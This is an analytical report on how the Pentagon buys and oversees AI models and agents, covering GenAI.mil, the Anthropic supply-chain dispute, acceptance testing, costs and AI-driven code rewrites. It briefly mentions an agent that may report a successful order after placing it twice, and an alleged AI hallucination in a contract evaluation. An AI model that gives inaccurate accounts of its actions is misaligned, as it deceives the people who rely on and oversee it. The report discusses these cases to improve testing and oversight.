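On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The companies were to help develop agentic workflows, which are sequences of tasks that AI agents carry out. Albon calls the agreements contracts but does not specify their legal type. Because $200 million is a ceiling, the Pentagon may have spent much less than $800 million in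 total.

The Pentagon did not say which missions the work would support. Its announcement seems as vague as Maven's early contracts, although the agreements themselves may be more specific. Signing with four companies at least gave the Pentagon alternatives, and it needed them within a year.

Three of the four now supply models to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI portal, though it is unclear how much of that work the 2025 agreements pay for. The portal opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It offered only Google's Gemini until August 31, 2026, when the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Officials had said in December that other models would follow soon, but adding them took almost nine months. All three models have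 security approval to handle sensitive but unclassified data.

The number of users grew much faster than the choice of models. James Mazol, a senior research official, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of 2025. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reports 1.5 million GenAI.mil users for June 2026, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports nearly 1.7 million in early July. In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about 500,000 of them used it almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, another official claimed more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two totals cannot both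 be current, and Mazol was probably quoting an old figure, since his matches the one from July.

These counts show that people can get access easily, but they are weak evidence that the software saves time. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) cites one official who said staff could not bring work to the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. An order like that increases use whether or not the work improves. A second official said that 20 minutes with Claude, Anthropic's model, on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's setup of GenAI.mil, which could not work inside an email inbox and had no application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the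 military could gain more from connecting the models it already has to its other software than from adding another model.

### From chatbots to agents

In a memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered seven AI projects, several of which involve agents. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant's paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, describes the projects' aims. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, described their progress that May in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*.

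| Effort | Purpose | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | Agents for battle management and decision support | The AI office planned to put agents into command systems such as the Maven Smart System |
| Swarm Forge | Competitions to find and expand new ways of fighting with AI | The AI office had invited companies to submit proposals |
| Enterprise Agents | Agents for office work | Mapes described the aim but no results |
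| Agent-building tools on GenAI.mil | Agents that staff make for their own tasks | Staff had made 100,000 by April 2026, according to an official |

Neither account gives a vendor, contract type, price or number of users for the first three. They were still mostly plans in May, so it is too early to judge them.

The tools for staff have spread much further. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which Google sponsored, reports that 40,000 agents were created in the first week of Google's Agent Designer and more than 500,000 since. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had expected a handful. The larger figure comes from Google and doesn't show how many of the agents were used more than once.

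Many of them may also do less than the word "agent" suggests. The official who complained about the missing API also said, "I can't build agents", although a Pentagon team had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to do so seven weeks earlier. The official may have lacked access to the tool, but more likely meant agents that can act in other software, while many of the half million are chatbots with saved instructions and documents. ChatGPT's military version, for example, lets employees make custom chatbots for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. A chatbot can draft the form, but without a connection to the travel system it can't submit it, detect a rejection or try again.

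Few results have been reported for these tools either. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that helps Army units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, streamline their work. According to Hale, officials have also described using GenAI.mil to write reports for Congress. That probably saves hours of drafting, but Congress uses such reports to oversee the Pentagon, so the harm from an undetected error could outweigh the time saved.

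Stanley said in September 2026 that the department was reconsidering how to integrate agents and map the work they would do. The Air Force skipped a similar step with ECSS.

### How a model service differs from a delivered system

A delivered system such as OCX changes only when somebody modifies it under the contract. With a model service, the Pentagon pays to send requests to a model that the vendor keeps replacing with newer versions.

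A new version of a model can be better on average but worse at a particular job. Suppose a supply clerk has written instructions that make a model copy part numbers from badly scanned forms and leave illegible digits blank. The next version may read more forms correctly but guess the illegible digits. The depot would then order some wrong parts even though nobody there had changed anything, and the clerk might not find out until the parts arrived.

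Hegseth's January memo requires a schedule with vendors that lets the military deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". Courtney found that the services' security approvals routinely take three to six months or longer. By the time a model is approved, the company may have released a successor. The memo also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Courtney argues that the board can only deal with delays one at a time after they arise, and recommends a permanent certification route with different levels of scrutiny.

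There is a good case for the 30-day rule, because military software has often been obsolete by the time it was delivered, and a model that led the field a year ago may now be well behind. But the rule leaves less time to find the faults that matter in military work. Hegseth accepted that tradeoff in the memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That tradeoff is easier to defend for a tool that drafts travel forms than for an agent that recommends targets, so a single deadline for both makes little sense.

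A test result applies to one version of a model and to the tasks that the testers tried, so acceptance testing has no natural end. A sensible buyer would keep a set of realistic tasks with known answers, run them on each new version, and stay on the old version until the new one passed. The buyer also needs a contract that keeps the old version available long enough to finish the tests. The Pentagon's test manual already requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, because a model may have memorized the answers. Agents need more elaborate tests that check what they did as well as what they wrote, because an agent that reports a successful order may have placed it twice.

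Courtney adds that each military service sets its own standard of evidence for AI tests. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. Some retesting is worthwhile, since Maven's models did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. Courtney agrees that different uses need different tests, but wants common rules on matters such as sample sizes so that one service can build on another's work. The Purdue study found related gaps in the software acquisition pathway's guidance on AI.

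### What heavy use could cost

Many vendors charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than a word. They charge for both the text a user sends and the text the model writes. Agents use many more tokens than chatbots because they work in steps. A chatbot that reads a 9,000-token document and writes a 1,000-token answer uses 10,000 tokens. An agent that takes ten steps, rereading the document and writing 1,000 tokens at each one, uses about 100,000, and more if it also rereads its earlier results.

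The table illustrates how the annual cost would grow. It is not an estimate of what the Pentagon pays. The figure of 500,000 heavy users is Mazol's. The other inputs are assumptions, including the price, which is not taken from a vendor's price list or a Pentagon agreement.

| Illustration | Chat | Agents using ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Tasks per user per working day | 10 | 10 |
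| Working days per year | 250 | 250 |
| Tokens per task | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per year | 12.5 trillion | 125 trillion |
| Assumed price per million tokens | $5 | $5 |
| Annual cost | $62.5 million | $625 million |

If only one task in five went to an agent, the bill would be $175 million, almost three times the cost of chat alone. A tenfold fall in the price per token would offset the added cost of moving every task to agents, and vendors may also discount text that a model rereads. The total therefore depends on the price per token and the number of tokens each task uses, both of which can change quickly.

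The Pentagon's budget process is poorly suited to such a bill. Planners work roughly two years ahead, and by the time the money arrives, staff may be using agents for work nobody had planned for. A forecast based on the 80,000 users of early 2025 would have been too low by a factor of about 20 just 18 months later. Federal agencies generally can't spend more than Congress has provided, so a popular service could run out of money partway through the year. Officials would then have to ration it or take money from something else.

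A fixed fee per user would make the budget predictable, but the vendor would probably charge a higher fee or limit how much each person could do. Stanley has proposed reducing the cost of inference (running a trained model to answer requests) by matching the size of the model to the job. A small, cheap model can probably sort emails as well as a large one. He also worried about the supply of computing power, because companies are adding AI to nearly everything they sell. Even if an office had enough money, its vendor might lack the capacity to serve it.

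### The dispute over permitted uses

A model service also comes with the vendor's terms of use, and in 2026 the Pentagon lost one of its four suppliers because of a disagreement over those terms. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). By then the military was using Claude in classified systems, including the Maven Smart System.

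The Pentagon insisted that it must be able to use the software it buys for all lawful purposes, partly because a commander in the middle of an operation should not have to work out whether a planned use breaches a company's policy. In its view, elected officials and courts decide what the military may do. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use it considers wrong or unsafe, and a law written before a technology existed may not adequately restrict the technology's use.

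| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept the term |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in Pentagon systems is a significant supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
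| August | A federal judge in San Francisco finds one of two designations unlawful |
| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

In ordinary procurement, a buyer that can't accept a vendor's terms lets the contract end and buys from a competitor. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk went further by also restricting defense contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Because the cases were separate, the company could win in San Francisco and lose in Washington.

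The Washington case concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued integration of Claude presented a national security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's petition argues the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required.

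The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for this prediction, because appeals courts grant few such requests.

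*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. The F-35 program had too little power over its supplier, whereas here the Pentagon could threaten a company's business with other defense contractors. That power is useful in a negotiation, but it could also discourage companies from selling to the military or lead them to charge more for the risk. There is little sign of either effect so far. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI all kept supplying models and that generals began calling smaller AI companies as well.

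The Pentagon could have avoided much of the disruption by settling permitted uses before it came to depend on Claude. Instead, it changed an important requirement after the product was in service. Such changes have repeatedly been expensive in its conventional programs too.

### What replacing Claude involved

The Pentagon could not simply switch Claude off, because it was built into several other systems. In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The 180 days expired on September 2. About a week later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and that Palantir's work, including the Maven Smart System, had moved months before. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*,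 relayed a BBC report of October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, and that Claude's integration into other systems had delayed the move.

The change took about seven months from the removal order, far less time than replacing the F-35's logistics software has taken. Language models are easier to exchange because several companies sell close substitutes that take in and produce ordinary text. Engineers still have to get the new model approved for classified networks, connect it, rewrite instructions that suited the old one and check the results, but they don't need the old model's source code.

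Officials describe the change as a success. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had no operational impact, as Stan reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Both men had reasons to play down the disruption, and neither said what the change cost or compared accuracy before and after it. Users can judge a model's speed more easily than they can notice that it misses slightly more relevant reports than the last one did.

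Michael also admitted that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since any company might fall behind its competitors. The Pentagon now wants several models and says it is building an architecture that prevents dependence on one vendor. In his January memo, Hegseth similarly told program managers to require documented interfaces that other companies can use without the main contractor's help.

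That will protect the Pentagon only if it also applies to the software around the models. Palantir still supplies the platform that connects Maven's models to military data, and replacing it would be a much larger job than replacing Claude. The agents on GenAI.mil could also make the Pentagon dependent on Google. If staff have made half a million of them in Google's tool, the Pentagon would need a way to export the agents' instructions, documents and connections before it could drop Google as quickly as it dropped Anthropic. It would be cheaper to demand that export function now, while most of the agents are simple.

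### Who can test these systems

The offices best placed to judge whether a new model is good enough have few staff. The Pentagon's AI office runs its Responsible AI program, which is meant to make military AI safe and trustworthy. By February 2026 the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts for this work, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

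GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2026, reports that the department had 378 uses of AI that February, or 126 for each of the three employees. The ratio exaggerates the problem, because the services and defense agencies are responsible for carrying out the policy. But they rely on the AI office for guidance and on a council where they are supposed to share solutions. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing GAO's findings, reports that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Air Force officials told GAO they had trouble learning about other organizations' practices while setting up their own oversight. The council is meeting again but still has no charter. The Pentagon agreed to define the council's role and address the staffing shortage.

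GAO also asked ten Pentagon organizations about one AI use each. Four respondents said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases are too few to show how common these gaps are. But the three uncertain answers are worrying because monitoring is the main protection against a model that changes after purchase.

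The Pentagon also moved the AI office down the hierarchy in August 2025, from reporting to the deputy secretary of defense to reporting to the research and engineering chief. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Mapes disagreed, saying the move made AI more prominent and let the office work faster. Both could be right, since the office could field AI faster and still lose some of its power to tell a service to wait.

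Independent operational testing has shrunk more sharply. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 126 civilian posts to 30. Only 106 of the posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the cut was slightly smaller in practice. The number recovered to 45 by that September, according to Scanlon. DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year, partly because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. DOT&E closed two divisions, including one that had handled emerging technologies, but created a unit for cybersecurity.

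Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove work that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that DOT&E staff said they had received more programs than before, some in fields they did not know. A halt in contractor support also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

DOT&E has the least oversight of the programs that move fastest. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programs on the Pentagon's fast track for weapons, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. Staff feared that the services might use the fast track to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. Scanlon points out that GAO found a risk but no confirmed case of troops receiving a weapon with an undetected fault. The oversight count suggests that DOT&E has little spare capacity to take on chatbot services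 such as GenAI.mil, but because it covers weapons, it does not measure how well anyone tests those services.

The military services have their own test organizations, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon's policies for the software pathway included some leading practices, such as continual user feedback, that were largely missing from those for major weapons and the fast track. Congress also told the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop standards and test procedures for AI models. Once testers have a good set of tasks, a computer can rerun them cheaply whenever a vendor releases a new version. But people who understand both the model and the military job still have to write the tasks and decide which failures matter, and the Pentagon is short of such specialists.

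## What AI changes in writing, replacing and buying software

Programmers wrote the code in ECSS, OCX and ALIS by hand, which is the best reason to doubt that their history applies to the next purchase. When code takes years to write, a bad early decision is very expensive to reverse. In 2026, AI agents rewrote large programs in days or months, for roughly one engineer's annual pay. If the Pentagon could do the same, it could discard a failed design and try another before the need had changed.

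### Three large programs written by AI

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude model rewrote Bun in 11 days. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of websites, outside a browser. Its 535,496 lines of code were in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and their mistakes caused crashes and leaks. The new code is in Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

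Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating each Zig pattern into Rust. One agent then translated each file, and two others checked the translation for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Sumner tried this method on three files before running it on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. Two minutes into the first full run, the agents began undoing one another's work, so he changed their instructions and resumed.

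*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in Rust. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support, and estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a harder case, in which AI agents wrote a program with no earlier human code to copy.

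| Project | Size | Time | People | Cost of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of old code | 11 days | One engineer supervising | About $165,000 |
| GitHub's agent software | Over 800,000 lines of new code | About 3.5 months | One main engineer and a team | About $120,000 |
| OpenAI's new program | About a million lines of new code | 5 months | Three engineers | Not published |

All three accounts come from people at companies that sell AI coding tools, and companies rarely publicize rewrites they abandoned. Lines of code also measure activity better than usefulness. But Bun's code is public and many people use it, so outsiders can check at least that case.

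### Why Sumner could trust code that nobody had read

No person could have read a million lines of new code in 11 days, so Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks on one of the platforms where it runs. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that those tests were in a different language from Bun itself. They could therefore check the Rust version exactly as they had checked the original. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner adopted the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms.

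The tests still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, where something that worked before the rewrite failed after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites*, Vaughan (2026) calls Bun a cautionary tale about what passing tests proves, citing 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, sections where Rust's compiler does not fully enforce its memory protections. He is right that passing tests is little evidence about behavior the tests don't cover. The number of blocks is weaker evidence, because the old Zig code lacked those protections throughout, and Sumner says only about 4 percent of the new code is inside such blocks. Willison notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version since a June 17 release, and few users seem to have noticed.

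### Which military systems an agent could copy

A rewrite like Bun's needs the source code, a working original and a way to compare the two versions. Several of the Pentagon's old systems still work, so they meet the second requirement. The Pentagon could run the comparisons below, but it is not known to have done so.

| Working system | How to check a copy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Army pay software | Run both versions on the same month's records and compare each soldier's pay | The copy would repeat old errors and still need connections to the new personnel system |
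| GPS ground control | Compare the corrections each version calculates from recorded satellite data | The copy would lack the functions that OCX was meant to add |
| ALIS, for the F-35 | Compare which aircraft each version clears to fly | The Pentagon has struggled to get the source code, and many parts records are wrong |
| Air operations center 10.1 | Replay past exercises through both versions | Many offices own its 43 applications |

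Pay is probably the best candidate, because the correct output is a sum of money and the military has years of past results. A team might have to write most of the tests itself, but agents can help by recording what the old system does with each input.

As ALIS shows, the cost of code may now be only a small part of the problem. ALIS has about 8 million lines, 15 times as many as Bun, so translating it at the same cost per line would take about $2.5 million of AI use. The actual cost would be higher because ALIS consists of dozens of connected applications and nobody has tests for it like Bun's. Even at 100 times that estimate, translation would cost a small fraction of the $17 billion the Pentagon once expected to spend on ALIS. Cheap translation makes source code rights more valuable because a buyer that has the code and good tests can hire almost any competent company to do the work, rather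 than having to negotiate with the original vendor.

The military is funding research on this kind of work. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the TRACTOR program to automate the translation of C, an older language with similar memory problems, into Rust. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, competing AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. Those systems used models well behind today's. The judges also knew where the flaws were, which made success much easier to measure than it would be in an old logistics system.

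Copying doesn't help when the aim, as with ECSS, is to replace the old procedures.

### Brooks's two kinds of difficulty

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks, who led the Pentagon's 1987 study of military software, divided the difficulty of software into two parts. Essential difficulty lies in the problem itself, such as working out what a system must do and how its parts should fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools available for expressing the solution.

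In the earlier hydraulic pump example, deciding whether a second officer must approve the request is an essential difficulty, while getting the approval screen to run without leaking memory is an accidental one.

Brooks predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He argued that better languages had already removed much of the accidental difficulty, and that removing the rest could bring a tenfold gain only if that remainder made up more than nine-tenths of the work.

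Rewriting Bun was almost entirely what Brooks called accidental work. The old program had already settled what the new one should do, down to its quirks, and the purpose of the rewrite was to get rid of memory errors. The rewrite therefore does not refute Brooks, even though the AI saved roughly 99 percent of the time that, by Sumner's estimate, three engineers who knew the code would have needed, which was about a year. OpenAI's program is a better challenge to Brooks, because agents wrote it without an existing program to copy. But people presumably still had to decide what they wanted, and the line count does not measure how long that took.

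### How much time faster coding would save

How much AI shortens a whole program depends on how much of the schedule is coding. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes a share *p* of the schedule and AI makes coding *s* times faster, the new schedule is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the original.

Defense contractors' reports give a rough value for *p*. A Pentagon form presented by its program analysis office, PA&E (2000), divides contractors' software hours into six categories, from requirements analysis to operational testing. SEI, the Carnegie Mellon institute that helped test the software pathway, describes the reports as the most extensive software data the Pentagon owns. Coding, including unit tests, took about 35 percent of the hours on projects that finished on time or early and about 39 percent on projects with above-average delays.

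| Coding's share of the schedule | Time saved if coding is 10 times faster | Time saved if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 27 percent | 30 percent |
| 35 percent | 31.5 percent | 35 percent |
| 39 percent | 35 percent | 39 percent |
| 80 percent | 72 percent | 80 percent |

If defense projects resemble the middle rows, making coding ten times faster would cut development time by about a third. Improving the AI much further would save little more time.

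This estimate probably overstates how much AI would speed up a whole acquisition, because the contractors' reports leave out the years before the contract. Suppose a system takes eight years from the first statement of need to its first users, and the contractor's software work takes four of them. Coding then takes 35 percent of those four years, or about 17 months. Making it ten times faster would save about 15 months, and the program would still take almost seven years.

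Hours of work are also an imperfect measure of calendar time. GAO's *Scheduling Software Development* lists staff, budgets and unfinished earlier tasks among the factors that determine a schedule. If programmers are waiting for another office to define an interface, as they were on OCX, writing code faster won't get the software finished sooner.

In the same reports, late projects spent 21 percent of their hours on requirements and design, compared with 32 percent for projects that finished on time. Hasty planning may have caused the delays. Or the late projects may have planned just as thoroughly, then needed so many hours of rework that planning became a smaller share of the total.

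### Where the work goes instead

Even in Bun's case, writing the code took less time than the work that followed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first complete translation took about two days, and none of it worked yet. Agents then needed about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors that stopped the code from compiling. Most of the remaining time went into getting the tests to pass and cleaning up. After the merge, the team went through 11 rounds of security review.

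AI can speed up finding software flaws more than it speeds up fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those reports may be recent, so the gap may partly reflect normal repair time. Still, somebody has to confirm each flaw, change the code without breaking anything and get users to install the new version.

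Bun's team runs a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun around the clock and sends any failure to Claude, which reproduces the fault and proposes a fix for a person to review. By July, this had led to around 15 proposed fixes. The team can keep up with these fixes because it owns the code, has good tests and can release a new version whenever it wants. A military program office often has none of these advantages.

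Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Bun's rewrite had checkable answers, while deciding how four services should calculate pay is open-ended, at least until somebody with authority has chosen the rules.

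### If agents do the rest of the work too

The assumption above that AI speeds up only coding is already out of date, because agents wrote, reviewed and debugged Bun. If a project divides its hours about evenly between design, coding and testing, and agents make coding ten times faster and testing twice as fast, the saving in total hours rises from about a third to almost half. Better agents could reduce the hours spent on all three.

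AI may help most with requirements, because it makes the quick prototypes that Brooks recommended much cheaper to build. A team could build three versions of a parts-tracking system in a week and let depot clerks try each with their own incomplete records before the Army signed a large contract. Testing requirements this way addresses one of the oldest causes of failure in the Pentagon's programs, which is a stronger argument for AI than coding speed. The Army would still have to lend the clerks, give the team access to real data and find an official willing to abolish the unnecessary steps they discover.

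Agents can also draft test plans and the documents needed for an authority to operate. How much time this saves depends on why approval takes months. The wait could shrink a lot if engineers spend most of that time writing, but if the documents sit in a queue for the few people allowed to accept the risk, faster drafting will lengthen the queue.

The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction requires people to approve AI changes that affect safety or security. If a weapon program produced as much new code as Bun's rewrite, about a million lines, and all of it affected safety, one person reading 500 lines an hour would need about a year to read it. The instruction doesn't necessarily require line-by-line reading, and good tests are often better at finding faults than a tired reader. But officials will have to decide what evidence they accept in place of reading, or they will lose most of the time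 the agents save.

### AI in the choice of contractors

Officials have also started using AI to help choose suppliers. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* reports that the Pentagon has said it used AI to help evaluate bids in several recent competitions. In April 2026 the Army awarded Valid Evaluation a contract worth up to $2 million to develop AI for evaluating proposals (HigherGov, *W5170126CA108*).

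The lawsuit in Defense One's headline concerns support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), Trax offered to do the work for about $420 million, but the Army chose Southwest Range Services at about $449 million because it considered that proposal technically better. Evaluators had marked Trax down for planning to mirror the range's organization when it took over the existing staff. Trax objected that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded the criticism was a mistake.

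GAO denied the protest in May because it found that the mistake had not affected the result. The official who chose the winner listed Trax's supposed weakness when comparing the bids, but he based his explanation on Southwest Range's strengths and did not discuss the weakness in it. GAO's public decision does not discuss AI.

Trax sued in late July, calling the false weakness a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports the Army's position that the deciding official did not use AI. Trax says the Army would not say whether the board did. The board's use would matter because, according to Trax, the official simply adopted its findings. If AI also produced the strengths credited to Southwest Range, GAO's reason for calling the error harmless would be weaker.

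The allegation is plausible but unproven, since a person skimming a long proposal could easily have made the same mistake. The case is more useful as evidence about the records, because a losing bidder apparently could not find out whether a person or a program had written the judgments against it.

No federal acquisition rule specifically covers the use of AI to evaluate bids. That makes it harder for a company to prove a violation, but agencies still have to show that their decisions were reasonable. Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, thinks an agency will have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed what the AI produced.

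In January 2026, GAO rejected an earlier protest in which Salient CRGT alleged that a Pentagon agency had improperly used AI to evaluate bids for an information technology order. The order went to a company whose price was well below Salient's $550 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Omni Fed to Proceed With $472 Million IT Order From DOD Agency* (2026).

Contractors and their lawyers also make errors when they use AI. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* describes a military contract appeals board that struck a brief because more than 70 percent of its citations were inaccurate. In the Court of Federal Claims, where Trax has sued, two people representing themselves in separate cases cited the same nonexistent decision.

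AI could save an evaluation board weeks of reading, but a bid protest can take longer than that. The Army asked for the White Sands bids in May 2025, and the dispute was still going 14 months later. Two protests also delayed the start of ECSS. An evaluation board could reduce the risk of a protest with little extra work by recording, for each strength and weakness, whether AI suggested it, which page of the proposal supports it and who checked that page.

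## Which failure causes are likely to recur with AI agents

Eight causes explain most of the problems in the Pentagon's earlier software programs, and AI agents will affect some more than others. An agent can write the code to connect two databases in an afternoon, but it has no authority to abolish a regulation or accept a security risk.

In the table, a cause "recurs" if it will probably do about as much damage to agent programs as it did to older ones. It "changes form" if the same weakness will probably appear in a different part of the purchase, and it "eases" if it will probably do much less damage. The forecasts run to the end of 2031. Most of the evidence comes from well-documented failures, so it is a better guide to how each cause does damage than to how often it does so.

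| Cause | Programs that show it | Programs that escaped it | Sign in current AI purchases | Forecast | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable or missing requirements | OCX, DIMHRS, early Maven | Jigsaw, which had one clear task | The Pentagon named no missions when it announced its 2025 agreements with AI companies | Changes form | Most agent contracts set error limits, and officials reject releases that exceed them |
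| Unchanged work procedures | ECSS, DIMHRS | Navy ERP | Staff made over 500,000 agents while officials were still considering how to map the work | Recurs | Agents cut delivery times at several bases that kept their old approval rules |
| Late integration | AOC 10.2, OCX | Jigsaw, which needed few connections | An official said GenAI.mil could not connect to other software | Eases | Agents that pass a pilot still need over two years to connect to live databases |
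| Vendor lock-in | ALIS | Maven's language model, replaced within months | Palantir's platform, and agents built in Google's tool | Changes form | The Pentagon moves a widely used agent platform to a new vendor within a year |
| Optimistic estimates | ECSS, OCX, DCHRMS | Ten of 24 business systems in GAO's 2025 assessment | Buyers budget for training a model and forget the cost of running it | Changes form | Most programs keep yearly spending on agents within 25 percent of budget |
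| Scarce expert staff | ECSS, OCX | Maven, according to its officials | The AI office had filled three of ten Responsible AI posts by February 2026 | Recurs | Vacancies stop delaying tests and contract awards |
| Slow security approval | OCX, where security work came late | Jigsaw, in use within four months | Approval of a new model often takes three to six months | Eases | Approval still routinely takes three months in 2029 |
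| Reluctance to cancel | ECSS, OCX | Maven's small vendor trials | Agencies had retired at least three of 13 AI purchases by February 2026 | Eases for pilots, recurs for platforms | Failed pilots keep their funding for over a year, or officials promptly end a large platform that misses its targets |

### A spare-parts agent, from pilot to wide use

Suppose the Army buys an agent that orders spare parts. A mechanic asks for a hydraulic pump, and the agent finds the part number, looks for a pump in stock, checks the depot's remaining budget and places the order.

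The pilot covers one depot and one database. The agent drafts 40 orders a day, and a clerk who knows the stock checks each one and corrects the two that are wrong. An order that used to take 20 minutes now takes five, so everyone is pleased. But the contract requires only faster ordering. It sets no limit on wrong orders, and it doesn't distinguish a duplicate order, which wastes money, from an order for the wrong pump, which keeps a vehicle out of service for a week.

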